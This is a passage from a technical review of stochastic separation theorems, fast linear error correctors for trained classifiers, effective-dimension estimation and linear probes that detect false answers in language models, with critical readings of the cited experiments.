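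*General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin, 2020) gives explicit limits for more specific families, and several of these limits are exact. For points spread evenly through a 100-dimensional ball, with α = 1, the expected number of inseparable pairs is below 0.01 if and only if there are fewer than about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ points. For points with independent coordinates in a 500-dimensional cube, an earlier formula guaranteed separation for only 141 points, even with the largest possible variance, while the new one guarantees it for 48 million. *Linear and Fisher Separability of Random Points in the d-dimensional Spherical Layer* (Sidorov and Zolotykh, 2020) had also tightened the estimates for points in a shell between two spheres.

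The exact limits depend heavily on the tails of the distribution. The next table shows how many points are all separable from each other at α = 0.8 with probability above 99%.

| Distribution | 50 dimensions | 100 dimensions | 200 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread in a ball | 17,900 | 2.2 × 10⁹ | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Standard normal | 164 | 93,800 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Exponential tails, same in every direction | 43 | 6,660 | 1.3 × 10⁸ |

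Many common distributions are log-concave, meaning the logarithm of their density is concave. Such a density has no separate peaks, and its tails fall at least exponentially. For log-concave distributions in general, the limit grows only like exp(b√d), where b is a constant. Grechuk and colleagues show that it can't grow much faster, using independent coordinates with exponential tails as a counterexample. In that case, one coordinate is occasionally so large in both x and y that the others can't offset its effect on the inner product. For strongly log-concave distributions, whose tails fall at least as fast as a normal distribution's, the limit again grows exponentially in d.

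Points can be separable even when they form clusters. One theorem covers mixtures of strongly log-concave clusters whose centres are close enough to the overall centre, relative to the typical length of a vector. Another model starts with arbitrary points, however clumped, and shifts each by a random amount. If the shifts can reach half the radius of the ball, 100,000 points are separable with a probability of 99.98% in 1,000 dimensions, provided the discriminant for each point is centred on that point's original position. If the shifts can reach only a tenth of the radius, a similar guarantee requires about 20,000 dimensions.

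### The known error and the next one

These theorems guarantee that a hyperplane can separate an error that has already happened from the known correct decisions, but a useful corrector should also catch new errors.

If new errors were spread through the ball in the same way as correct cases, the corrector would almost never catch one. With α = 0.8 and d = 100, a random new correct case has a chance of about 2 × 10⁻²¹ of landing on the error's side of the hyperplane, which makes false alarms extremely rare. But a random new error would have the same chance of landing there, so the corrector would reject almost nothing except the original error and near copies of it.

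In example (a) of the previous section, where the classes differ only by a mean shift of 1.4, adding dimensions makes individual points easier to isolate but does not help separate the two classes. In 100 dimensions with α = 0.8, one hyperplane separates a typical known error from more than eight billion correct decisions with a probability of 99%, but the chance that it also catches the next error is less than one in a billion. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much, because the direction of a single error ranks new errors above correct cases with an AUROC of only about 0.55, compared with 0.84 for the best possible map.

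Perfect separation of the data used to fit a detector is poor evidence that it works, and only its results on new answers are informative. When there are at most d + 1 examples in d dimensions, a hyperplane can usually separate any subset of them from the rest, as Grechuk and colleagues note. A probe fitted to 2,000 answers, each represented by 4,096 numbers, could thus separate "true" from "false" perfectly even if someone had assigned the labels by tossing a coin.

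A corrector can catch new errors if they resemble old ones. For instance, a pedestrian detector might repeatedly mistake the same kind of lamp post for a person, which would produce a cluster of similar representations. Grechuk and colleagues describe correctors that separate a whole cluster of known errors, together with its surroundings, from correct decisions. They suggest that a network can learn an object from one or a few examples if its representations of that object are compact. Catching new errors this way requires errors to lie close to one another but far from correct cases. The theorems don't show that real errors are arranged like this, so it has to be tested in the field.

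Grechuk and colleagues warn that the ability to correct an AI system by isolating one input with a hyperplane also makes it possible to attack the system. An attacker could use such a hyperplane to make the system fail on that input alone.

Zhang (2026), in *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds*, likewise argues that theorems about points within one dataset can't be applied directly to the separation of two real datasets. Zhang instead proves a theorem for two classes. It assumes that the classes have different means, the coordinates are independent, and the total variance stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of coordinates, d. The limit reflects the observation that representations of one category of object lie near a surface of few dimensions. Because of this limit, the spread of each class along a random direction shrinks towards zero as d grows.

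The theorem also requires the projection direction to meet a condition Zhang calls non-singularity. Along a random direction, if the distance between the two means stays fixed, the gap between the projected means and the spread both shrink in proportion to 1/√d, so their ratio doesn't improve. The designer still has to find a direction along which the means differ. Independent coordinates are another strong assumption, since whitening removes correlations but not every form of dependence.

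### How many dimensions does a real representation have?

The limits grow exponentially with the dimension, so the choice of dimension in the formula matters a great deal. The number of coordinates in each vector can be very misleading. If all the representations lie along a straight line, the data are one-dimensional, even if each vector has 4,096 coordinates.

Gorban and colleagues estimate an effective dimension from separability itself. They measure how often one point fails to be separable from another, and then look for the dimension in which evenly spread points would fail equally often. Albergante, Bac and Zinovyev (2019), in *Estimating the effective dimension of large biological datasets using Fisher separability analysis*, turned this idea into an algorithm:

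1. Subtract the mean and keep only the principal components whose variance is more than a tenth of the largest.
2. Whiten the data and scale every vector to length 1.
3. Compute the inner product of every pair of points, and find the share of the other points that exceeds α for each point.
4. Average these shares to get p̄, the chance that a random pair is inseparable.
5. Find the dimension m in which points spread evenly over a sphere would have the same p̄.

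The last step uses the formula

p̄ = (1 − α²)^((m−1)/2) / (α√(2πm)).

Gorban and colleagues tried the method on 13,233 photographs of 5,749 well-known people. The face-recognition network FaceNet turned each photograph into 128 numbers, which the first step reduced to 57 principal components. At α = 0.8, the average p̄ was 7.6 × 10⁻⁵. The formula gives 10 × 10⁻⁵ for 15 dimensions and 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ for 16, so they put the effective dimension at about 16. At α = 0.9, the estimate was 14. When they counted only pairs of photographs of different people, the estimates rose to 27 and 19 respectively.

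These dimensions give much weaker guarantees. For points spread evenly in a 128-dimensional ball, the excluded-ball bound allows about 10²⁴ correct cases. With the measured p̄, summing the failure probabilities guarantees only that a random photograph can be separated from about 130 others with 99% probability, or from about 44,000 if the others all show different people.

In the actual data, 3,826 photographs (29%) were inseparable from at least one other photograph at α = 0.8, but only 37 (0.3%) were inseparable from a photograph of someone else. Nearly all the failures therefore came from clusters of photographs of the same person, which FaceNet is designed to place close together. Two pairs of identical images had also been mistakenly labelled with different names, and no map could have separated them.

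Clusters also explain why the estimated dimension changes with the threshold α, since an evenly spread cloud would give the same dimension at every threshold. Albergante and colleagues list several ways real data can be spread unevenly. The points may form a few clear clusters, lie near a surface of few dimensions, or gather in many small, fuzzy groups that ordinary clustering methods miss. All of these lower the effective dimension. The estimator did well on a standard set of artificial shapes. For a 70-dimensional cube, it came close to the true dimension, while most other methods gave much lower values.

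A single dimension estimate may not describe a whole cloud of points. *Local intrinsic dimensionality estimators based on concentration of measure* (2020) computes a separate estimate for each point, which can reveal regions of different dimension in the same data. The estimated dimension is proportional to the exponent in the separation bound, so Grechuk and colleagues warn that a formula whose exponent is wrong by a factor of two makes the estimate wrong by the same factor. Researchers still use the method, and *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) applies it to learned embeddings.

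*High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (2020) considers 30 or 50 dimensions already large for Fisher separability, so a representation can benefit without having hundreds of effective dimensions. But the effective dimension only indicates how easily single points can be isolated. In example (a) it would be high, and the two classes would still overlap. Conversely, errors may be easy to detect in a cloud with few effective dimensions if they all lie on one side.

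### Curved structure and the remainder

If a representation has both a low-dimensional structure and a high-dimensional remainder, Gorban and colleagues suggest first extracting the low-dimensional structure and modelling it with nonlinear methods. The residuals, which are what is left of each vector, may then be spread out enough for the separation theorems to apply and a linear discriminant to work on them.

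In a cat classifier, for example, the animal's pose and the lighting might account for most of the variation, and the representations might lie near a curved surface with a few dimensions. A nonlinear map could learn which parts of that surface tend to produce errors, and it would be practical to train because it has few inputs. The residual, which is the difference between a representation and the nearest point on the surface, might reflect an unusual object in the background that a linear corrector could detect.

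For data with pronounced clusters, Gorban and colleagues propose finding the clusters, building a classifier that assigns new cases to them, and fitting separate linear discriminants within each cluster. The cluster assignment is the nonlinear step. They report that, in their experience, this works much better than applying the theorems to the whole data cloud at once, but they give no figures. It may help because nearly all the inseparable pairs in the face data belonged to the same person's cluster.

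The split has its own risks. Subtracting a surface from the data doesn't guarantee a high-dimensional residual, so the designer should measure the residual's effective dimension too. Residuals also tend to have little variance, so whitening them amplifies noise along with any signal. A linear map of the residual can't detect errors that differ from correct cases mainly in their position on the curved surface, however many dimensions the residual has.

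## What did the first linear error correctors achieve?

Between 2016 and 2021, Gorban, Tyukin and their co-authors built correctors based on the separation theorems and tested them on pedestrian and face detectors and on classifiers of hand signs and everyday objects. The correctors needed little computation and often worked perfectly on the errors used to fit them, but results on new errors were more mixed. One corrector removed 90% of a face detector's false alarms, while another caught about 70% of an image classifier's mistakes but also rejected about 30% of its correct decisions. Gorban and Tyukin co-authored every study in this section, so none is an independent check on the others.

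### Four demands on a corrector

The owner of a finished AI system may no longer have the data or computing power to retrain it. Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain*, therefore set four demands. A corrector should:

- be simple
- leave the system's existing skills intact
- learn quickly and without iteration, so that a formula gives the weights in one pass
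- correct new mistakes without undoing earlier corrections.

*One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (Gorban, Burton and colleagues, 2016) contains an earlier list, which also required a corrector's elements to be "able to generalize", meaning that they should work on cases outside the fitting data. The later list omits this requirement, so a lookup table that stored every known error and rejected only exact copies would meet all four demands without ever catching a new error.

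### The recipe and its cascades

The basic method starts by centring the representations, dropping the minor principal components and whitening the rest, as in the separation theorems. With one known error, the score of a new case is again its inner product with that error. With several known errors, the weights come from the Fisher formula and are close to the errors' average. The last step sets the threshold, commonly at the lowest score among the known errors.

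This threshold catches every known error by construction, so a test on those same errors can measure only how many correct decisions the corrector also rejects.

Designers can also chain correctors into a cascade. They treat the system and its first corrector as a new system, collect its remaining errors, and add another corrector for them. Removing the correctors restores the original system. If each corrector can only reject decisions, a later one can't undo an earlier correction, but wrongly rejected decisions accumulate. *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* compares this to technical debt, because each added correction may lower the chance that the next one succeeds. It proposes periodically retraining the model on labels from the corrected system.

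A smaller kind of cascade uses two linear units for one group of errors. The first unit rejects the errors and, by mistake, a few correct decisions. The designer then fits a second unit to separate those correct decisions from the errors, and the pair rejects a decision only if both units do.

### Pedestrian detection

Gorban and colleagues trained VGG-11, a standard image-recognition network, on 114,000 pictures of pedestrians and 375,000 other pictures. It made no mistakes on these training pictures but raised false alarms on new ones. They represented each picture as a vector of 4,096 numbers from one of the network's last layers. The corrector examined only positive detections, so it could remove false alarms but not find pedestrians the network had missed.

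The simplest test was to separate one false alarm from the 114,000 correct detections in the training set. Without whitening, a corrector built from the false alarm also rejected 2.1% of the correct detections on average, or about 2,400 pedestrians. With whitening and either 50 or 2,000 principal components, 25 correctors, each built from a different false alarm, rejected no pedestrians. This confirms on real data that a hyperplane can isolate a single error, but each corrector only had to catch the false alarm it was built from.

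One linear unit could also separate a group of 25 false alarms from all 114,000 correct detections. The separation failed with 50 components but succeeded consistently with more than 87.

The next tests used street videos from outside the network's training data. Gorban and colleagues fitted a new unit for each video, using that video's false alarms. For two of the videos, they report the results of a support vector machine (SVM), which is fitted iteratively and so doesn't meet the requirement for one-pass learning.

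| Video | Frames | Correct detections, before and after | False alarms, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 288 | 490 → 489 | 31 → 0 |
| Linthescher | 1,208 | 4,288 → 4,170 | 9 → 0 |

The INRIA result is excellent, but in the Linthescher video the unit lost 118 correct detections to remove nine false alarms, which is probably a bad trade for a pedestrian detector. The unit had also already been trained on those false alarms, so removing them did not test it on new errors.

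A third video, filmed in Nottingham, had 435 frames with 2,896 correct detections and 189 false alarms. An SVM removed 13 of the false alarms without losing a correct detection. A Fisher unit with 2,000 components removed single false alarms without losing any correct detections, but it lost more of them as the number of false alarms in its fitting data grew, and its performance deteriorated faster than the SVM's.

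The Fisher unit's one advantage was that it removed considerably more false alarms than were used to build it. These extra removals appear only in graphs and are the study's only evidence about new errors. The extra false alarms came from the same short video, so some may have been the same object in successive frames.

### Sign-language digits

The next study used a classifier that made many more mistakes. In *Fast Construction of Correcting Ensembles for Legacy Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2018), Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues trained a version of the Inception image network to recognise the American Sign Language signs for the digits 0 to 9, using 1,000 photographs of each. It correctly classified 82.4% of 10,000 further photographs. Of its 1,760 errors, 410 involved the sign for 4 and ten involved the sign for 0.

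This time the researchers fitted correctors to 1,408 errors and 6,592 correct decisions, and kept 352 errors and 1,648 correct decisions for testing. They reduced the representation to 174 principal components and whitened it.

Apart from a few modest groups, the whitened errors were almost perpendicular to one another, which makes it difficult for one linear unit to catch many of them. Suppose a unit uses the average of k perpendicular errors, each of length 1, as its direction. Each error's inner product with that average is 1/k, so the unit's threshold can be at most 1/k if it is to catch them all. If correct decisions also have length 1 and are spread evenly in all d dimensions, their scores average 0, and a threshold of 1/k is √(d/k) standard deviations above that average.

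With 174 dimensions, this gives the following distances:

| Errors per unit | Units needed for 1,408 errors | Threshold, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,408 | 13 |
| about 5 | 298 | 6 |
| about 19 | 76 | 3 |

With a threshold three standard deviations from the average correct decision, one unit rejects about one correct decision in 1,000, but 76 units together would reject between 7% and 8%. Similar errors are much easier to separate from correct decisions. If every pair among 19 errors had an inner product of 0.5, the threshold would be almost ten standard deviations away instead of three.

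Tyukin and colleagues therefore grouped the errors with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, then moves each centre to the middle of its group. They fitted one linear unit, or a pair of units, to each group. They counted a case as an error if any unit or pair flagged it.

On the fitting data, using more clusters removed more errors, and pairs of units lost almost no correct decisions. On the held-out data, the gains from adding clusters levelled off, and single units caught up with pairs. Tyukin and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. They suggest that differences between the errors may also have contributed, since it is hard to predict new errors from earlier ones that have little in common.

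The correctors still helped on the held-out photographs. The classifier could decline to answer when its highest output score was below a threshold, and the researchers compared it with and without correctors across a range of thresholds. At low thresholds, where the classifier answers most often, the correctors removed what the researchers call "significant proportions" of the errors. They show the results only as curves, so the exact share is hard to state. The test included 352 new errors, enough to detect a substantial effect, but all the photographs came from one collection.

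### From single errors to clusters

If each cluster has its own unit and all the units are active at once, every added unit is another chance to reject a correct decision. Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues (2019) changed the rule in *Blessing of dimensionality at the edge* so that only the nearest cluster's unit scores a new case.

They tested this on a simple face detector applied to street footage from Montreal. Measured against a stronger face detector, it produced 21,896 correct detections and 9,372 false alarms. They used half of each group for fitting and the rest for testing. With 200 principal components, a single linear unit removed 90% of the false alarms in the test half (roughly 4,200) and lost about 5% of the correct detections (roughly 550). Using 100 clusters improved the results noticeably, while keeping 6,000 components led to overfitting.

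This is the group's strongest result on new errors, but the corrector used the 12,288 pixel values of each picture rather than the detector's internal representation. Both halves also came from the same footage, so near-copies of a false alarm may have appeared in both.

A single unit probably succeeds here mostly by detecting a shift in the mean, rather than by isolating individual errors. Tyukin and colleagues explain this with two balls of radius 1 whose centres are a short distance apart. As dimensions are added, the points in each ball spread less along any one direction, so even a small gap between the centres can separate most of the points. If the gap is 0.4 and the threshold lies halfway, at most 1.7% of each group falls on the wrong side in 200 dimensions, but the same bound is 66% in 20 dimensions. The unit can also detect new errors, as long as they share the shift.

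### What the 2021 paper proves about clusters

*High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* extends the separation theorems from points to clusters. In the simplest version, each cluster lies inside a small ball of radius R. The proof follows the excluded-ball argument for single points, except that the excluded ball's largest radius grows from 1/(2α) to 1/(2α) + R(1 + 1/α). For α = 0.9 and R = 0.1, this radius rises from 0.56 to 0.77.

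The larger excluded ball lowers the limits, but they still grow exponentially with the dimension. If the centre of an error cluster is drawn at random from a distribution that is not too concentrated, the cluster is separable with 99% probability from up to 30 other clusters in 50 dimensions, about 93,000 in 100 dimensions and 860 billion in 200. Under the same assumptions, the limit for single points in 100 dimensions is about 9 × 10¹⁸.

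Clustering helps catch future errors because the number of points in each cluster doesn't matter. A hyperplane that separates an entire ball from the correct decisions will also catch any new error that falls inside the ball, even if the designer had only a few examples from which to locate it. A hyperplane built to isolate a single point isn't guaranteed to catch new errors near that point.

Another theorem in the paper allows elongated clusters, which vary a lot in a few directions and very little in the rest. It requires the position of the cluster's centre to remain uncertain even when the cluster's orientation is known. If a cluster stretches far enough along the line from its own centre to the centre of all the data, no hyperplane can separate it even from that central point.

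These theorems, like those for single points, assume that errors are placed at random, and they don't prove that the next error will fall inside a known cluster.

The paper tests the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers trained a network on nine of the classes, and it correctly labelled 84% of the training pictures and 73% of the test pictures. They then built a "multi-corrector" from the network's errors on the training pictures, using 20 principal components and ten clusters. A dispatcher sends each new picture to the linear unit of the nearest cluster.

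The number of clusters has to suit the amount of data. In a related task, the same method was used to teach the system to recognise a tenth class, trucks, and the benefit levelled off at about ten clusters. With 300 clusters and 300 components, each unit had only about 170 pictures to learn from, and performance collapsed. Fitting the ten-cluster version took 1.3 seconds on a laptop, while training the network on the same laptop had taken about ten hours.

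On 9,000 test pictures not used in fitting, the multi-corrector caught about 70% of the network's errors (roughly 1,700 of 2,430) but also rejected about 30% of its correct labels (roughly 1,970 of 6,570). The error rate among accepted labels fell from 27% to about 14%, but the corrector rejected about 41% of all labels. The paper compares different numbers of clusters and choices of layers, but it doesn't compare the corrector with the network's own confidence, so it doesn't show how much of this improvement a simple confidence threshold could have achieved.

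## Which directions should a linear projection keep, and how many?

Most of the correctors in the last section first reduced the representation to its leading principal components, keeping 20 to 2,000 of them. Because PCA does not use the labels, these components may miss the direction that separates errors from correct decisions. A designer can instead take the difference between the class means, use labels to search for directions, or derive directions from the model's weights. In the most detailed comparison, on language models reading true and false answers, keeping every coordinate and penalising large weights worked best. A few well-chosen directions do better when there are only a couple of hundred labels.

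### Many directions, one output

Suppose that a designer keeps k directions, stores them as the columns of a matrix V, and fits a logistic regression with weights β to the k numbers Vᵀz. Its score is

βᵀ(Vᵀz) = (Vβ)ᵀz

Logistic regression on k projected coordinates uses a single weighted sum of the original coordinates, with weights Vβ, where the columns of V are the kept directions and β contains the regression weights. This is true even if a corrector keeps 100 directions, because k only limits which weighted sums it can use. A small k leaves few weights to estimate, but the best direction may lie outside the subspace that the k directions span. If a nonlinear map takes the k numbers as input, as in several of the detectors below, k also limits how many independent weighted sums the output can depend on.

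### The mean-shift study

Lee and colleagues ran their comparison on three base models with seven to eight billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models processed 4,135 supplied answers from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions; 20,000 supplied dialogue replies from HaluEval; and 5,848 from FaithDial, where replies should stay faithful to a source text. The researchers represented each input by the vector of 3,584 or 4,096 numbers at its last token (word piece). They used five-fold cross-validation, testing each map on each fifth of the examples after fitting it to the other four fifths.

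The table gives averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset. Every method in it ends in one weighted sum.

| Method | Directions kept | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference of class means | 1 | 0.834 |
| Difference of means plus four further directions | 5 | 0.891 |
| Partial least squares, then logistic regression | 2 | 0.910 |
| Shrinkage discriminant analysis | all | 0.920 |
| Singular value decomposition, then logistic regression | 100 | 0.929 |
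| Partial least squares, then logistic regression | 5 | 0.941 |
| Logistic regression with a strong L2 penalty | all | 0.952 |

These scores may be somewhat inflated. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, with about five answers to each in the data. Lee and colleagues describe balancing the folds by label but don't mention keeping a question's answers together, so similar answers may have landed in both the fitting and the test data. Lee and colleagues also picked the best layer for the main probe with hindsight. Always using the middle layer gave 0.941 and always using the last layer gave 0.918, so a poor choice of layer can lower the score as much as a poor choice of directions. Averaging the probes of five layers, selected by cross-validation within the fitting data, gave 0.954 without hindsight.

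### Why variance is a poor guide

A direction can contain all of the signal but account for very little of the variance. Suppose z has two uncorrelated coordinates. The first has variance 100 and the same distribution in both classes. The second has variance 1 within each class, and its class means are 1.4 apart. If the classes are equally common, the second coordinate accounts for about 1.5% of the total variance. PCA with one component keeps the first coordinate, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, and discards the second, which would have given 0.84.

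Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern. The direction between the class means accounted for less than 3% of the variance, although the means were 1.2 to 1.7 standard deviations apart along it. They computed variance-based directions by singular value decomposition (SVD), which gives the same directions as PCA when the data are centred. On TruthfulQA, five of these directions gave an AUROC of only 0.795, and reaching 0.925 required 100.

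The 100 directions do well because an average direction out of 4,000 holds only 0.025% of the variance, so a mean shift with even a tenth of the permitted 3% would hold 12 times the average. PCA is thus a reasonable way to remove thousands of minor directions, but a poor way to find the best five.

Partial least squares (PLS) uses the labels to choose its directions one at a time. The first is the direction that covaries most with the label. With two classes, this is the difference between the class means. PLS then subtracts from every coordinate the part that an example's score on this direction predicts, and finds the direction in the remainder that covaries most with the label. Five PLS directions reached 0.926 on TruthfulQA, about the same as 100 SVD directions.

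The subtraction can reveal coordinates that look useless on their own. In an earlier example, errors shifted the mean of the first coordinate by 1 and left the second unchanged, and the two had a correlation of 0.8. The first PLS direction is then the first coordinate. If the classes are equally common, the best prediction of the second coordinate is 0.64 times the first. Subtracting this prediction leaves a remainder whose class means differ by 0.64, so PLS selects the second coordinate next. The Fisher discriminant, which cancels the noise that the coordinates share, is a combination of these two directions.

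### From 0.834 to 0.952 with a better direction

The same cancellation of noise probably explains most of the gain in the table. The raw difference of means and the penalised logistic regression each produce one weighted sum, so the rise from 0.834 to 0.952 comes entirely from a better choice of weights. If the scores were normally distributed, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of true answers would catch about 39% of false answers with the raw difference and 76% with logistic regression.

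Some of this noise may come from an answer's topic. On paired data, taking the difference of the means cancels whatever the two members of a pair share, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). For example, a true and a false answer to a question about Napoleon share their topic, so the topic drops out of the estimated direction. But a new answer is scored on its own, and its topic can still raise or lower its score. Coordinates that reflect the topic but not the truth of the answer can help remove this effect. A probe can therefore give weight to a coordinate only to cancel noise, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) points out.

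*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe's direction a "filter", from which a concept is easiest to read, and the difference of means a "pattern", along which the representation moves when the concept changes. The paper recommends the pattern for specifying a concept, but an error detector needs the filter. The choice matters most when detection is hard, since the two directions can be nearly identical when the classes are easy to separate. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them on compassion and honesty in two models. The cosine between them was 0.98 or 0.99 for compassion, where the classes were easy to separate, but fell to 0.80, an angle of about 37 degrees, for honesty in the Qwen model, where the classes overlapped more.

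Shrinkage discriminant analysis moves gradually from one direction to the other. It replaces the estimated covariance matrix Σ in the Fisher formula with a mixture,

(1 − λ)Σ + λτI

where I is the identity matrix, τ is the average variance and λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the result is the Fisher discriminant, and at λ = 1 it is the raw difference of means. In the two-coordinate example, the weights are (1, −0.8) at λ = 0, (1, −0.4) at λ = 0.5 and (1, 0) at λ = 1, up to a common factor, with AUROCs of 0.88, 0.84 and 0.76.

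Using no shrinkage is best there because the covariances are known exactly. When the covariances are estimated, too little shrinkage can make the direction perform very badly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) shows that if there are fewer examples than coordinates, a very small λ leads to a direction along which the fitting examples of each class have no spread. Such a direction separates the fitting data perfectly, but that is little evidence that it will separate new answers.

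An L2 penalty on logistic regression works similarly. An extremely strong penalty makes the weights tiny and proportional to the difference of means, and weakening it moves them towards the unpenalised solution. The best setting in the study, C = 0.001, lies between these extremes. It isn't clear how much the penalty helped, because Lee and colleagues give two averages for unpenalised logistic regression on the base models, 0.928 in one analysis and 0.950 in another.

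Whitening all the coordinates before fitting the penalised logistic regression lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.952 to 0.790. Whitening amplifies noise in the directions with the least variance, which the correctors in the last section dropped first. On TruthfulQA, each fit used only about 3,300 answers, fewer than the number of coordinates.

Lee and colleagues note that shrinkage discriminant analysis, at 0.920, closes 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952. They conclude that most of the signal's apparent complexity comes from the difficulty of estimating covariances, not from nonlinear structure that a detector could exploit. The explanation based on covariances is plausible, but both ends of the gap are linear maps, so closing it can't show whether there is also nonlinear structure.

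### What is left without the mean shift

After Lee and colleagues removed the component along the difference of means from every representation, a linear classifier's average AUROC fell to 0.499, about chance. They take this drop as confirmation that the direction is necessary.

Removing that component gives the two classes the same mean in the fitting data, so a linear classifier had to fail here, whatever the data. The Fisher weights are Σ⁻¹ times the difference between the class means, which is now zero. For logistic regression, the gradient of the loss at zero weights is proportional to the same difference, so zero weights are optimal. Small differences between the means remain in the test data, so the result is 0.499 rather than exactly 0.5.

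The remainder can therefore still be useful despite this result, even to a linear map. In the two-coordinate example, removing the mean shift leaves only the second coordinate, which has an AUROC of 0.5 by itself, but adding it to the first raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88. In the study, adding four directions from the remainder also raised the AUROC, from 0.834 to 0.891.

It also does not rule out a remaining nonlinear signal. In example (b) earlier, the class means are equal from the start, yet the squared length reaches an AUROC of 0.92.

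Lee and colleagues offer separate evidence against a difference in spread. On TruthfulQA, they listed the variances along the 20 leading principal directions of each class, and the two lists had a correlation between 0.96 and 0.98. But multiplying one list by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so it would still be exactly 1 if every variance among the false answers were 1.5 times its counterpart among the true ones, as in example (b). The lists also don't show which way the directions point.

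Another of their tests used the 20 directions in which the two covariance matrices differ most, and reached 0.834. But they passed these 20 coordinates to a logistic regression, which can use a difference in means but not in spread. Their finding that a small neural network did no better than logistic regression is more relevant evidence.

### Fewer labels, fewer directions

Averaged over six of the nine combinations, logistic regression on three PLS directions beat logistic regression on all the coordinates with 200 labelled examples or fewer, but did worse with 500 or more. Keeping only three directions rules out most of the weighted sums that could fit the noise in a small sample, but it also rules out better directions that logistic regression on all the coordinates can find with more labels.

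A second study, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured how much a full probe depends on its fitting data. It fitted each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the weight vectors of the two least similar fits. The median cosine between them was 0.82 for a Llama model and 0.84 for a Qwen model, against 0.99 for the difference of means. The difference of means is therefore easy to estimate precisely, though it isn't the best direction.

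The crossover between 200 and 500 examples may not apply to an error corrector. The study had plenty of both true and false answers, but a corrector may have many correct decisions to learn from and only a few dozen errors, as in the pottery test.

Another way to use fewer numbers is to keep only some of the individual coordinates. Lee and colleagues selected coordinates with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and then refitted the probe. With 200 coordinates, about 5% of the total, the AUROC was 0.933, and with 50 it was 0.896. With 100 coordinates picked at random it was 0.840, slightly higher than for the raw difference of means over all 4,000 or so. Of the 20 coordinates with the largest weights, only four were the same in all five folds. Many coordinates evidently contain overlapping information, so a designer can drop most of them with little loss in performance, but can't infer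 much from which ones remain.

### Directions from the model's own weights

A model's weights are available without any labelled errors, and they show which directions of the representation the model uses. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *HARP*, apply this idea to language models. The last step of such a model multiplies the representation by a matrix W, called the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of scores from which the model picks the next token. SVD writes this matrix as

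W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_d u_d v_dᵀ

The vectors vᵢ are perpendicular directions in the representation, and the singular values σᵢ run from largest to smallest. Moving the representation a distance of 1 along vᵢ changes the list of token scores by a vector of length σᵢ.

HARP keeps the 256 directions with the smallest singular values, which have the least influence on the next token. Hu and colleagues call them the "reasoning subspace" because they think the model stores intermediate results there that it doesn't express directly. They support this by showing that removing these directions hardly changes which tokens rank highest, but that follows from choosing the smallest singular values and doesn't show that the directions contain reasoning.

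After this linear projection, a small nonlinear neural network turns each token's 256 numbers into a score, and the highest token score becomes the answer's score. On the models' own answers to four sets of questions, HARP reached AUROCs between 0.840 and 0.929. Among sizes from 32 to 1,024 directions, 256 worked best, which is 6% to 7% of the representation's dimensions. Replacing the chosen directions with random ones from the same SVD lowered the AUROC from 0.881 to 0.686 on TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B. A version with the same number of features but no projection scored 0.707. The study doesn't compare HARP with a penalised probe on the full representation, so it doesn't show whether the projection works better than keeping every dimension.

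HARP's scores also depend heavily on how the researchers split the data. They had the model answer each question ten times, and their code divides these answers at random between the training and test sets. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) calculate in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* that about 94% of the questions the model can answer therefore appear in both sets. When they reran the code with all answers to a question in the same set, the AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.13, to between 0.68 and 0.89.

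Some of what remains reflects how hard the questions are. The test data include questions that the model never answers correctly, so a detector can score better by recognising hard questions. Sharma and colleagues therefore also measured how well a detector separates right from wrong answers to the same question. On this measure, HARP scored 0.68 on TruthfulQA with both models. On TyDiQA-GP, where each question comes with a passage that contains the answer, it scored 0.83 with one model and 0.76 with the other.

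Work on image classifiers at the University of Bologna uses the opposite end of the SVD. In the doctoral thesis *Theory and Applications of Pervasive Signal Processing*, Manovi (2026) combines a layer's weights and biases into one matrix and keeps the directions with the largest singular values. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) explain this choice in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*. Among all projections to the same number of dimensions, this one allows the best average reconstruction of the layer's output for random inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. Real representations have strongly correlated coordinates, so these directions may not be the best for the inputs a layer actually receives.

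Very few directions can be enough to preserve a classifier's decisions. In a small network with ten classes, Manovi reduced a layer from 1,024 directions to nine and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy. Nine is a natural choice because the averages of ten classes can differ along at most nine dimensions.

Detecting the classifier's mistakes is harder. The Bologna method groups each layer's projected vectors into clusters and uses the training data to estimate how common each class is in each cluster, which gives a list of class probabilities per layer. The "peephole" score measures how closely these lists match the usual pattern for the predicted label. For two networks trained on photographs in 100 classes, Manovi reports AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.87 for this score, compared with 0.87 and 0.90 for the networks' confidence. Capelli and colleagues found that the peephole score did slightly better at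 the threshold where each score accepted 95% of the correct labels. It accepted 63% and 55% of the wrong labels, compared with 65% and 57% for confidence.

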